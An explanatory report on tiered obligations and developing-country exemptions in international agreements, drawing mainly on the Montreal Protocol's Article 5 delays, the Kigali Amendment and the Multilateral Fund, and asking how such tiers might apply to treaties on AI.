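# Tiered obligations and developing-country exemptions in international AI agreements

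## Why agreements bind some countries less than others

Many international agreements, especially in environmental and trade law, contain tiered obligations, which put states, or sometimes companies, in classes with heavier or lighter duties. A rich state may have to act at once, while a poorer one gets extra years, a looser limit or money towards the cost. The usual model is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty against ozone-destroying chemicals, which let developing countries start ten years late. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, in *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), calls it arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. Governments have recently begun to discuss international rules for artificial intelligence, and some people who propose such rules want to reuse the Protocol's provisions, but whether those provisions suit AI depends on the purpose they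 are meant to serve.

### The problem of consent

A treaty binds only its parties, which are the states that agree to it and the European Union where it joins in its own right. Agreement usually takes two steps. A government first signs the treaty, which shows support. Signing already obliges it to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on Europe's AI convention. The full text binds the government only once it ratifies the treaty, often after a vote in parliament.

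So a great deal rides on whether a government thinks joining is worth the trouble. Very roughly, it joins if

B + H > C

where C is the cost of meeting the duty, H is any help it receives, and B is what it gains from being inside the agreement rather than outside. B is smaller than it looks. If the treaty will succeed anyway, a small country enjoys the repaired ozone layer (or the safer AI systems) whether or not it joined, so that benefit drops out of the comparison. What remains is trade with the other parties, a vote on later rules and some reputation. C, meanwhile, can be crushing for a poor state even where the text asks exactly the same of everyone. A uniform rule therefore tends to lose countries that did little to cause the harm and see no reason to pay for it, along with countries that could not pay if they wanted to.

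Lighter terms work by lowering C or raising H. Suppose a duty costs 100 a year for ever, and the government discounts future costs at 5 per cent a year. The burden, seen from today, is 100/0.05 = 2,000. Put the start off by ten years and it falls to 2,000/1.05¹⁰, or about 1,230. That is a cut of nearly two-fifths, with no change in what the country must finally do. (The numbers are invented, but the size of the effect is typical of long delays.)

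Delaying or exempting some countries' obligations burdens other countries. The harmful activity continues for longer where the delay applies, and regulated activity may move to places where the rule is weaker, which is known as leakage. An exemption that persuades one country to join can also lead a rich country to refuse. In July 1997, a few months before the Kyoto Protocol set emission limits for industrialised countries alone, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that bound the United States without new commitments from developing countries in the same period. The United States never ratified Kyoto.

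Negotiators can instead ask less of every country. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, describes this happening with the Council of Europe's convention on AI. Germany, France and several other EU members, together with the European Commission, held that wide participation mattered more than an ambitious text. The United States, supported by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, also pressed for flexibility, especially over private companies. The EU governments could accept weaker terms because the EU's own AI Act already held them to stricter rules. Hoxtell expects the resulting exemptions, for most private-sector activity and for national security, to limit what the convention achieves. Tiers can avoid this compromise by keeping the rule strict for the countries where the danger is and relaxing it elsewhere.

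### Contribution, capacity and the need to develop

Negotiators have mostly relied on three grounds to justify giving a country lighter terms. The first is contribution, the idea that countries that caused more of the harm should do more about it. The second is capacity, meaning money, expertise and a working administration. The third is the need to develop, the claim that a poor country should not have to forgo growth that richer ones have already had.

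Under the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, all states share a duty, but its weight varies with their contribution to the problem and their means. The best-known statement of the principle is Principle 7 of the Rio Declaration of 1992, and the UN climate convention of the same year added the words "respective capabilities". At Rio, the United States accepted means, but not contribution, as a basis for differentiation. It agreed that developed countries should lead because of their wealth and expertise, but rejected any reading that implied liability or reduced what developing countries owed.

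Contribution to the problem is also the reason for differing obligations that applies least neatly to AI. Ozone loss and global warming build up over decades, so a country's contribution can be measured by its past emissions. Most of the feared harm from advanced AI has not happened yet, so contribution has to mean something like the present ability to build dangerous systems, which very few countries have. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capability are mainly in the United States and China.

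Gaps in capacity are easy to document. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, cite figures that put internet access at 27 per cent of people in low-income countries and 37 per cent in Africa, against 67 per cent worldwide. The United States alone has almost half of the world's data centres, and the cost of training a leading model may reach a billion dollars by 2027. But these figures mostly show which countries can build AI. A treaty would require countries to write and enforce rules, which is a different skill, and their legislation is better evidence of it. Okolo and Raji count about 13 African countries with AI strategies or draft policies as of July 2025, and find that a pending Nigerian bill lacks the technical specifications it would need.

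The grounds for giving countries lighter obligations conflict in China's case. China describes itself at the UN as a developing country, yet Okolo and Raji credit it with 69.7 per cent of AI patents, against 14.2 per cent for the United States. Patents are a crude measure of capability, but it is hard to think of any measure of present contribution that would qualify China for lighter obligations. An AI agreement that reused the customary idea of a developing country could exempt one of the two states whose restraint matters most.

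### What can vary

Lighter treatment can take four forms, and an agreement can combine them. A party may have less demanding duties, such as a looser limit or fewer reports to file. It may get a grace period, a fixed delay before it must meet an obligation that already binds others. It may receive help, such as money, equipment or training. And it may face milder consequences for a breach, such as a visit from technical advisers when another party would face trade restrictions for missing the same target.

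These four arrangements behave differently over time. A grace period ends automatically on a date known from the start. Lighter content lasts until somebody renegotiates it or the country "graduates" by no longer meeting the test for it. Help lasts as long as donors keep paying. Leniency over breaches is the least visible of the four and can undermine the other three, because countries can treat a strict duty as a light one if nobody enforces it.

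An agreement can also be flexible without tiers. Each party to the Council of Europe's AI convention can choose whether to apply the convention's provisions directly to private companies or take other measures to the same end. Norway has declared that it will apply the provisions directly, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. Rich and poor states have the same choice, so nobody has to decide which states qualify for it.

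### Tests for the lighter class

An agreement with tiers needs an eligibility criterion, which is the test that decides which tier each party belongs in. A criterion is exogenous if it rests on facts that a party cannot easily change in response to the rule, and endogenous if it rests on something the party chooses.

Free bus travel for people over 65 uses an exogenous criterion, because people cannot change their age to qualify. A water tariff with a lower rate for households that use less than a set amount is endogenous, because a household can change its measured use. It can take shorter showers, which saves water and may be the whole point of the tariff, or it can install a second meter and split the same consumption across two bills. Both are threshold responses, meaning changes in activity, structure, location or reporting made to fall on the side of a threshold with the lighter burden.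 Whether an endogenous test is a mistake therefore depends on which response is easier.

Some characteristics are easier to change than others. A government can do almost nothing about its country's population in the next five years, but it can do a fair amount about how many data centres the country hosts. A company can move its legal seat faster than a government can change either.

### Tiers of states and tiers of developers

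Treaties bind states, but companies make most of the decisions about the strongest AI models. Chesterman points to this mismatch in the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024. States committed in it to keeping their digital laws in line with international law, but only called on technology companies to respect human rights. An agreement must require its parties to pass rules for the developers (companies or other bodies that train AI models) under their control if it is to reach those developers.

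That leaves two places to put the tiers. An agreement could sort states, and give some of them five more years to set up a licensing system. Or it could place one duty on all states and sort developers, by requiring every party to license any developer that trains models above a certain size. Under the second design a country without large developers has next to nothing to license, so the burden falls unevenly even though the text treats all states alike. (It would still need officials able to check that there was nothing to license.)

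An agreement could base duties on both a country's class and a developer's size, but it would then need a rule for very large developers in lightly bound countries. If the country's class determines the developer's duties, the developer avoids the stricter ones that its size would otherwise bring. If size determines them, the country's exemption is worth less than it seemed.

Size, for this purpose, often means training compute: the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. (FLOP per second is a speed. Thresholds on training use the running total.) For the common kind of language model a decent estimate is

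training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. By this formula, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

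An inspector who did not know N and D could estimate the total number of operations from the hardware. Ten thousand chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. However the total is calculated, the developer chooses it, so a compute threshold is an endogenous criterion.

### AI diplomacy in late 2026

No binding global agreement sets numerical limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Countries have negotiated one treaty, which is not yet in force, and held many talks.

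The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature on 5 September 2024. Parties must assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and give people ways to challenge decisions made with such systems. The convention does not cover national defence, or research and development unless testing could interfere with those rights, so it probably excludes most training of new models. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU in May. According to LexBlog, the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards those three.

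The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have signed, but China, India and every African state have not, and Uruguay is the only signatory from Latin America. The looser text has therefore not yet attracted the broad range of countries that negotiators wanted, partly because parliaments are slow. Portfolio adds that governments may hesitate to accept limits if their competitors are not accepting them at the same pace. This is the same consent problem, but among rich countries.

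Many countries take part in United Nations talks on AI governance, but the talks don't bind any of them. The General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance as a place for discussion, and it first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the co-chairs saw some convergence on the view that gaps in computing power, skills and institutions decide which countries can develop and govern AI. The meeting also produced a plan to link existing initiatives through a "Dialogue of Dialogues". Chatham House says bluntly that this cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China.

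Countries have since argued openly over the need to develop. On 25 November a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on civilian AI by 79 votes to 57, over American and EU objections. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions, and CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) gives 42. The draft seeks wider access to AI for developing countries and warns against a monopoly of a few companies and states. The full Assembly takes it up in December, but its resolutions of this kind are only recommendations.

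Requiring every country's consent can weaken an agreement, as talks on autonomous weapons show. Nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty, but the forum works by consensus, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. On 21 November the forum's 128 members agreed only to work towards an accord by 2028 and left its legal status open, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

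The United States and China have set up their own AI dialogue, which was announced in September with a first meeting due by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and Beijing calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, plus a line for warning each other about AI incidents. Before the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump,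 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of this limits what either country may train. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. Beijing objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese state media report.

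## How the Montreal Protocol delays obligations for developing countries

The Montreal Protocol sets numerical limits, which AI diplomacy has not yet produced. Each party must limit its production and consumption of listed chemicals to a percentage of its own earlier level, and that percentage falls in steps, in most cases to zero. The first chemicals listed were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, and halons, used to put out fires. Article 5 allows developing countries to take these steps later than other parties.

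The treaty defines a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports, so a country that makes no CFCs still consumes whatever it buys abroad. It also weights quantities by the damage each chemical can do to the ozone layer. A kilogram of CFC-11 or CFC-12 counts as one kilogram, while a kilogram of halon 1301 counts as ten.

### The original terms

Under the 1987 wording of *Article 5*, as published by the Ozone Secretariat (the UN office that serves the treaty), a developing country that was party to the Protocol could delay each control by ten years "in order to meet its basic domestic needs". To qualify, it had to consume less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person per year, either on the day the Protocol took effect for it or at some point in the Protocol's first ten years. Consumption in the United States and western Europe was then around a kilogram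 per person. During the delay, the country's consumption could not exceed 0.3 kilograms per person per year.

Take a country of 50 million people that consumes 0.2 kilograms per person:

present use = 50,000,000 × 0.2 kg = 10,000 tonnes a year

ceiling = 50,000,000 × 0.3 kg = 15,000 tonnes a year

permitted growth = 5,000 tonnes a year, or 50 per cent

The country could increase its consumption by about 4.1 per cent a year for ten years before it reached the ceiling. The ceiling would rise if its population grew. With population growth of 2 per cent a year, the country would have 61 million people after a decade and could consume 18,300 tonnes. Its cuts would then start from its average consumption in 1995–97 or from 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower.

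The ceiling was far looser for countries that used very little. China had about 1.1 billion people in 1987 and India about 800 million, so at 0.3 kilograms per person they could together have consumed some 570,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of what the whole world was using. A per-person limit, though it sounds fair, does little to restrain total consumption in countries this populous, so the treaty relied on the delay ending to limit the total.

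The article did not define "basic domestic needs". At their first meeting, in 1989, the parties decided that a country could not use the phrase to justify expanding production of goods containing the chemicals in order to supply other countries (Ozone Secretariat, *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1993). A refrigerator factory, for example, could grow with its home market but could not use the delay to expand for export. The rule was meant to limit leakage, but applying it required someone to distinguish growth for the home market from growth for export, which is not always easy when a factory supplies both.

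A delay also does little for a country that cannot buy the chemical. Many developing countries made no CFCs, so producers in developed countries could exceed their own production limits to supply them. The extra amount was at first 10 per cent of the producing country's 1986 output, and 15 per cent once its production for home use had ended. A developed country that made 100,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1986 could therefore keep making 15,000 tonnes a year for Article 5 parties after it had stopped consuming any itself.

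### Later changes to Article 5

The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5* gives the current wording, which is several times longer than the 1987 text but has almost the same entry test. The cut-off date is now written as 1 January 1999 instead of "within ten years", which is the same day because the Protocol took effect on 1 January 1989. The test now refers to the chemicals in Annex A, the original CFCs and halons, because the parties have since added other lists. Article 5 parties also have a ceiling of 0.2 kilograms per person for the chemicals in Annex B, such as carbon tetrachloride, but that ceiling is not part of the entry test.

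The bigger change links compliance to help from other parties. In 1987 the parties undertook only to "facilitate" access to substitutes and to aid, credit and insurance. Under the current text, the ability of Article 5 parties to comply "will depend upon" financial cooperation and technology transfer actually taking place. An Article 5 party that has taken all practicable steps can notify the Secretariat that it cannot meet a control because this help was inadequate. The other parties must take up the matter at their next meeting, and they cannot start non-compliance proceedings against it until they decide. The duty is still not conditional on payment, since the meeting may decide that the help was adequate, but a poor country has a formal way to blame a missed deadline on the donors.

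Article 5 parties also gained a say over how long the delay would last. The parties can tighten limits on chemicals already on the list through an "adjustment", which binds every party without new ratification. If they cannot reach consensus, an adjustment needs the votes of two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the Article 5 parties and a majority of the others. Developed countries therefore cannot shorten the delay if most Article 5 parties oppose it.

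### Which countries counted as developing

The Protocol does not define "developing country", so the parties agreed on a list of about 130 countries at their first meeting. The list included China, India and Brazil, as well as Kuwait, Qatar, Singapore and South Korea, but not Turkey or South Africa. A listed country still had to pass the consumption test, and from 1990 it had to prove this with complete data before it could use the delay.

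The parties have changed the classification many times since. In 1991, in *Decision III/5*, they accepted Turkey as a developing country because the World Bank, the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) and the UN Development Programme all classed it as one. They also asked a working group to write criteria for future applicants. The group recommended judging each application separately instead of setting criteria, and the parties noted this advice in *Decision IV/7* of 1992. The published decision gives no reason for the advice, but it was probably that any general test would have put some countries' existing classification in doubt.

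In practice the parties continued to rely on other organisations' classifications. They admitted Georgia in 1996 and Moldova in 1997, citing for Moldova, in *Decision IX/26*, the same three organisations as for Turkey. When they admitted Turkmenistan in 2004, *Decision XVI/39* cited both its low consumption per person and its World Bank classification as a low-income country. Turkmenistan joined five years after the 1999 cut-off, so the cut-off evidently limited when a country could pass the consumption test, not when it could join the list of developing countries.

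South Africa's case shows how much developing-country status mattered. It joined in 1990 as a developed country, a classification based on an index that ignored the majority of South Africans, according to the Ministry of Environmental Affairs and Tourism's *Reclassification of SA to "Developing Country Status"* (1997). It therefore had to end its use of CFCs ten years early and paid about 3 million rand a year to help other countries do the same. It applied for reclassification, arguing that other environmental treaties treated it as a developing country and that it had consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person when it joined. The Ozone Secretariat's *Proposal by South Africa to be Classified as a Party Operating* (1997) confirmed that its 1986 use of CFCs was below that level, but added that the World Bank classed South Africa as an upper middle-income country, with an income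 of 3,160 dollars per person in 1995.

In *Decision IX/27*, the parties agreed to reclassify South Africa as a developing country after it promised not to return to chemicals it had already given up and not to ask for money to meet commitments that developed countries had made before then. The change still freed it from the yearly payment required of developed countries and gave its farmers five more years to replace methyl bromide, a soil fumigant. Ten years later, when all developing countries took on new duties, *Decision XIX/7* made South Africa eligible for assistance as well. The terms of the reclassification in effect preserved the gains South Africa had already made for the ozone layer, which seems a sensible condition for any country that moves late to a class with lighter obligations.

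The consumption test excluded some countries for a time. In 1993, under *Decision V/4*, the parties denied Article 5 status, which carries lighter obligations, to Cyprus, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates because each consumed more than 0.3 kilograms per person. Malta and Bahrain, excluded two years earlier, regained that status on the basis of new figures. Any of the six could also qualify by reporting lower consumption before 1999. All but Cyprus are Article 5 parties today.

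Classification depended on governments' own figures, so the parties guarded against self-serving revisions. Under *Decision VI/5* of 1994, a country without full data could hold Article 5 status only temporarily, normally for two years. A party could correct old figures, but the correction could not change its classification for the year in question. When the parties considered Brunei's status in 1997, it had revised its 1994 consumption to below the limit, but this could not change its classification for that year. Its 1995 consumption was also below the limit, so in *Decision IX/33* the parties readmitted it to Article 5 status from 1 January 1995.

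Countries that have permanently left the Article 5 class did so at their own request, and none appears to have been moved out simply because it became rich. Slovenia left in 2000 (*Decision XII/12*), Malta in 2004 (*Decision XVI/40*), Cyprus in 2005 (*Decision XVII/2*), Romania in 2007 (*Decision XIX/19*) and Croatia in 2013 (*Decision XXV/16*). No reason is given in the decisions on Slovenia and Malta, but all five countries are now EU members, and four of them made the request within two years of joining. EU law required them to meet the stricter limits anyway, so a later treaty deadline was no longer much use. Cyprus gave EU membership as its reason when it asked to change class under the climate convention, according to a document of that convention (UNFCCC, 2011).

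Countries also no longer lose Article 5 status because of the ceiling. Once the controls on CFCs and halons took effect, an Article 5 party's consumption had to fall well below 0.3 kilograms, whatever its wealth. Even in the early years, a party that exceeded the ceiling did not automatically lose its status. In 1992 the parties agreed to consider such cases individually, at the country's request, and to seek an "amicable solution" that might include a schedule of cuts and more assistance.

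### The timetables side by side

The Protocol now covers three families of refrigerant. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) replaced many CFCs because they do less damage to ozone. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced HCFCs, do not destroy ozone but are strong greenhouse gases. The parties added HFCs in 2016 through the Kigali Amendment. Percentages in the table are cuts in consumption from each party's baseline, the past quantity that the treaty uses as its reference.

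| Chemicals | Parties | Freeze | Intermediate cuts | Final cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Developed | July 1989 | 75% in 1994 | 100% in 1996 |
| CFCs | Article 5 | July 1999 | 50% in 2005, 85% in 2007 | 100% in 2010 |
| HCFCs | Developed | 1996 | 35% in 2004, 75% in 2010, 90% in 2015 | 100% in 2020 |
| HCFCs | Article 5 | 2013 | 10% in 2015, 35% in 2020, 67.5% in 2025 | 100% in 2030 |
| HFCs | Most developed | None | 10% in 2019, 40% in 2024, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 | 85% in 2036 |
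| HFCs | Article 5, earlier group | 2024 | 10% in 2029, 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040 | 80% in 2045 |
| HFCs | Article 5, later group | 2028 | 10% in 2032, 20% in 2037, 30% in 2042 | 85% in 2047 |

The final CFC phase-out date for Article 5 parties is fourteen years later than the one for developed countries, although people often describe Article 5 as a ten-year grace period. The 1987 treaty only required developed countries to halve their CFC use by the late 1990s. At London in 1990, the parties agreed on cuts of 50 per cent in 1995, 85 per cent in 1997 and 100 per cent in 2000. The Article 5 timetable in the table adds ten years to each of these dates. At Copenhagen in 1992, the parties brought the developed countries' end date forward to 1996, but Article 5 parties stayed on the London dates plus ten years, as paragraph 8 *bis* of the article now states explicitly.

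The gap between the two classes can therefore grow if the timetable for the strict class is tightened later. If an agreement lets that timetable tighten as evidence comes in, its drafters have to decide whether the other class's timetable tightens too. Leaving it unchanged, as happened with CFCs, widens the gap. Tightening it automatically keeps the gap constant, but removes the predictability that makes a grace period useful to a government planning its industry.

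For HCFCs, the parties wrote a separate timetable rather than adding ten years to the existing one. Article 5 parties originally had until 2040 to phase out HCFCs. In 2007, *Decision XIX/6* brought that deadline forward to 2030. Their freeze came seventeen years after the developed countries' freeze, but their phase-out deadline is only ten years later, so they have to make their cuts faster.

Under the HCFC phase-out, an Article 5 party may also consume an average of 2.5 per cent of its baseline a year from 2030 to 2040, mainly to service existing equipment. Because the limit is an average over the decade, a party with a baseline of 1,000 tonnes could use 250 tonnes over the ten years and could use most of it early, when it has more old air conditioners to repair. The allowance is small, but it means that owners do not have to scrap working equipment on 1 January 2030.

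### Two groups under the Kigali Amendment

Negotiators at Kigali divided developing countries into two groups. The amendment sets an ordinary Article 5 timetable and provides that the parties "may decide" to put a given country on a later one. It gives no criteria for the later timetable. A separate decision lists the ten countries on it: Bahrain, India, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. All other Article 5 parties, including China, are in the earlier group.

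The later group's freeze comes four years after the earlier group's, but its advantage is larger than that gap suggests. From 2028 to 2047, the permitted shares for each year add up to about 16.2 times the baseline in the later group, 13.0 times in the earlier group and 4.3 times in most developed countries. (Each country has its own baseline, so these totals show how lenient each schedule is, not how many tonnes it allows.) The later group must make most of its cuts at the end, when its members' permitted consumption falls from 70 per cent of their baseline in 2046 to 15 per cent in 2047. This cut of 55 percentage points in one year is much steeper than any the earlier group faces, and a government that has not prepared for it will have a strong reason to ask for more time.

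The earlier group finishes at 20 per cent of its baseline, while the developed countries and the later group finish at 15 per cent. Its HFC terms will therefore remain slightly lighter unless the parties adjust them.

The Kigali Amendment also has an exemption for high temperatures. Some substitutes for HFCs work less well in extreme heat, so a hot country can keep using HFCs in certain kinds of air conditioner if it has no suitable alternative. To qualify, a country must have had a peak monthly average temperature above 35 °C for at least two months a year over ten consecutive years. The parties list 34 qualifying countries. The criterion is exogenous because a government cannot change its country's climate to qualify.

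Neither heat nor poverty explains which ten countries are in the later group. Nine of them are on the list of hot countries, but India is not, and another 25 hot countries are in the earlier group. Those 25 include Chad, Mali and Niger, which are far poorer than Qatar or Kuwait. The Gulf states had a fair argument that air conditioning is a necessity for them and that substitutes were unproven in their climate. India and Pakistan could point to low incomes and to a demand for cooling that had hardly begun to grow. These arguments differ, but the ten countries made them together, in a negotiation that needed their agreement.

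Six high-income Gulf states qualify for Article 5 because of the 1989 list and their consumption before 1999, and the treaty does not require anyone to reassess their income. Meanwhile, Tajikistan, one of the poorest former Soviet states, has never joined the group with lighter obligations and must reach its final HFC cut in 2036, eleven years before Qatar. Countries have tended to keep their first classification because those that benefit from it have no reason to reopen it, and every adjustment needs the support of a majority of them.

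The later timetable matches duties to wealth badly, but it has worked better as a way to obtain consent. By October 2026, seven of the ten countries had ratified the amendment, all except Iran, Iraq and Qatar. Nobody can know how many would have ratified on the ordinary Article 5 terms, but for the other parties, bringing India's consumption under the amendment was probably worth a few years' delay by itself.

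### Whether Article 5 parties met their deadlines

In 1992 the parties noted with satisfaction that everyone who had reported data had met their obligations. We can learn little about the delay from these early compliance figures, because Article 5 parties did not yet have to make cuts and some countries had not reported.

The better test came between 1999 and 2010, and the Article 5 parties as a group passed it. Their reported consumption of CFCs had almost ended by the 2010 deadline. The main exception was a limited quantity that the parties had agreed to allow for asthma inhalers. Some countries missed intermediate targets. The usual response was a plan with new dates and technical help, as the parties had outlined in 1992, and most of these countries returned to compliance.

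The record on HCFCs is shorter but looks similar so far. A few parties, including North Korea and Libya, exceeded the freeze that began in 2013. By contrast, an official in Brunei said in 2024 that the country had cut its use of ozone-depleting substances by 61.8 per cent (Borneo Bulletin, *Brunei on track to meet Montreal Protocol goals*, 2024). That figure almost certainly refers to HCFCs, in which case Brunei was well beyond the 35 per cent cut then required and close to the 67.5 per cent due in 2025. This is weak evidence, because it is a government's own account of a very small market.

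No Article 5 party has yet had to cut HFCs. The earlier group's freeze has been in force since 2024, but it is fairly easy to meet because the baseline adds an allowance for HCFCs to HFC use. That group's first reduction is due in 2029. It is too soon to say whether splitting Article 5 parties into two groups has made compliance better or worse.

A country can also meet its consumption limits and still be left with a problematic stock of gas inside old refrigerators and air conditioners. The limits apply to what a country makes and imports each year, so gas already in equipment does not count again. The build-up of ageing refrigerant in Article 5 parties was on the agenda when the parties met in November 2025 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). A long delay makes this stock larger, because people keep buying equipment that needs the old gas.

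Companies committed the most serious known breach. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that worldwide emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, when production should have been close to zero. Later measurements traced roughly half of the increase, about 7,000 tonnes a year, to eastern China, where foam manufacturers had evidently gone back to using the chemical, which was cheap but illegal. China's reports to the Secretariat had shown no such production, so the country appeared to be meeting its deadline, and the breach was discovered only through air samples taken outside the country. Chinese authorities stepped up inspections, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to near their earlier level.

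## The money and trade rules that made the delay work

China, the source of much of the illegal CFC-11, joined the Montreal Protocol only in 1991, and India in 1992. Both could have had the ten-year delay from the start, because each used far less than 0.3 kilograms of the listed chemicals per person. They waited because they wanted money and technology, which the existing parties offered in London in June 1990. The treaty also restricted trade with countries outside it, and those restrictions were due to tighten.

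### Why ten extra years were not enough

A delay makes a phase-out cheaper, but the country must still pay the remaining cost, which could be large if it was still building its industry. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, counts twelve CFC factories in China and four in India by 1989. With only a delay, both countries would eventually have had to convert or close plants at their own expense, then buy substitutes from foreign companies.

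India worried most about that dependence. Some of the substitutes for CFCs would themselves be used for only a few decades, so Indian manufacturers might have had to pay foreign suppliers for two changes. Indian officials also objected to paying for damage that others had caused. Developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but consumed 88 per cent of its CFCs, according to Pfluger.

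The existing parties also had a reason to bargain, because China, India, Indonesia and Brazil faced no limit on CFCs outside the treaty. Pfluger cites a projection that growth in these four countries could double CFC production from its 1986 level, even if they all kept to the Protocol's terms. That looks too high, because the per-person ceiling would have held their combined use well below the world's total at the time.

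### The bargain in London

In 1989 China's environment commissioner proposed a fund that would help China give up ozone-depleting chemicals. Industrialised countries would pay for all of it and supply the more expensive substitutes free. The protocol's parties already accounted for over 90 per cent of production and consumption when they met in June 1990, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). But a hundred UN members had not joined, and two of them had over a third of the world's population. Mostafa Tolba, head of the UN Environment Programme, told the meeting that such countries needed incentives to skip the CFC stage of industrial development.

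Negotiators argued for days over technology. Developing countries wanted it at low cost, but the big chemical companies, backed by Western governments, said this would put them at a competitive disadvantage, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported during the talks. The result was Article 10A, which requires each party to take "every practicable step" to see that the best substitutes reach Article 5 parties on "fair and most favourable conditions". This obliges governments only to try, and the companies that owned the patents were not parties, so the article is weaker than the requirement to transfer technology that Pfluger describes. The new fund made up for some of this weakness because it could pay for patents and royalties.

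India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, then said she would recommend joining, a day after China made a similar announcement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990). Pfluger writes that both countries signed that month, but the meeting's report records only promises to recommend the treaty at home. A year later, the parties welcomed China's decision to accede, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament. India joined on 19 June 1992, according to Chronicle India's *Ratification of Kigali Amendment to Montreal Protocol*.

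The donors tied part of their money to these decisions. The fund's first budget was 160 million dollars for three years, with a possible increase to as much as 240 million if more countries joined. Britain offered at least 9 million, or 15 million if other major consumers joined. By the time the parties welcomed China's announcement in June 1991, they had agreed to raise the budget to 200 million.

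### How the Multilateral Fund works

Developed countries pay into the Multilateral Fund in proportion to their shares of the UN budget, which are based mainly on national income and so reflect ability to pay. Some delegates had wanted contributions based on each country's use of the chemicals in 1986, and several donors had accepted in the debate that the polluter should pay. Contributions must come on top of other aid.

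Only Article 5 parties can draw on the Fund. An executive committee with seven members from each class supervises the spending, and bodies such as the World Bank and the UN Development Programme help carry out projects. If the parties themselves cannot reach consensus on a decision about the Fund, they use the same voting rule as for tightening the limits, so neither donors nor recipients can set its policies alone.

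The Fund must pay "all agreed incremental costs" of complying. A cost is incremental if the factory would not have had it by continuing to use the old chemical. It is "agreed" only once the committee accepts it under common rules, which favour the cheapest effective option, exclude double counting and take savings into account. The Fund pays higher running costs only for a transitional period.

Take an invented factory that makes 50,000 refrigerators a year, each with a kilogram of CFCs in its cooling circuit and foam. New equipment costs 600,000 dollars, but 150,000 of that buys extra capacity, which the owner wanted anyway. Training and trials cost 50,000. The new chemicals add 2 dollars to each refrigerator, while better handling saves 20,000 dollars a year in wasted gas. If the Fund covers one year of running costs:

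equipment = 600,000 − 150,000 = 450,000 dollars

training and trials = 50,000 dollars

running costs = (50,000 × 2) − 20,000 = 80,000 dollars

agreed incremental cost = 580,000 dollars

The grant is $11.60 per kilogram of CFCs the factory used in a year, a figure the committee can compare with those for other projects. The owner pays for the extra capacity.

Paying to convert factories can also encourage people to build more of them. A company that expects a grant has less reason to avoid CFCs in a new plant, and a government has less reason to stop it. The committee therefore refused to pay for converting capacity installed after 25 July 1995. The cut-off worked because a factory is visible and has an installation date.

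The Fund can agree to pay far less than a country thinks the change will cost. Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement*, an Indian account, put the net cost of India's programme at about $1.6 billion, compared with about $24 million approved over four years. The comparison exaggerates the gap because the first figure covers the whole phase-out and the second only its beginning. The cost estimate also came from India, which had an interest in a high figure. But some losses were real and hard to claim. For example, households might have to discard working refrigerators because they could not get them refilled.

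The sums have been modest for a worldwide industrial change. *Investing in the Montreal Protocol to Tackle the Climate Crisis* (2023), a briefing by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, lists three-year budgets of between $450 million and $573 million from 1994 to 2023. The parties approved about $4.7 billion in the Fund's first 33 years, counting money carried over between periods only once. Chinese enterprises have received more than $1 billion, over a third of the total, according to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth.

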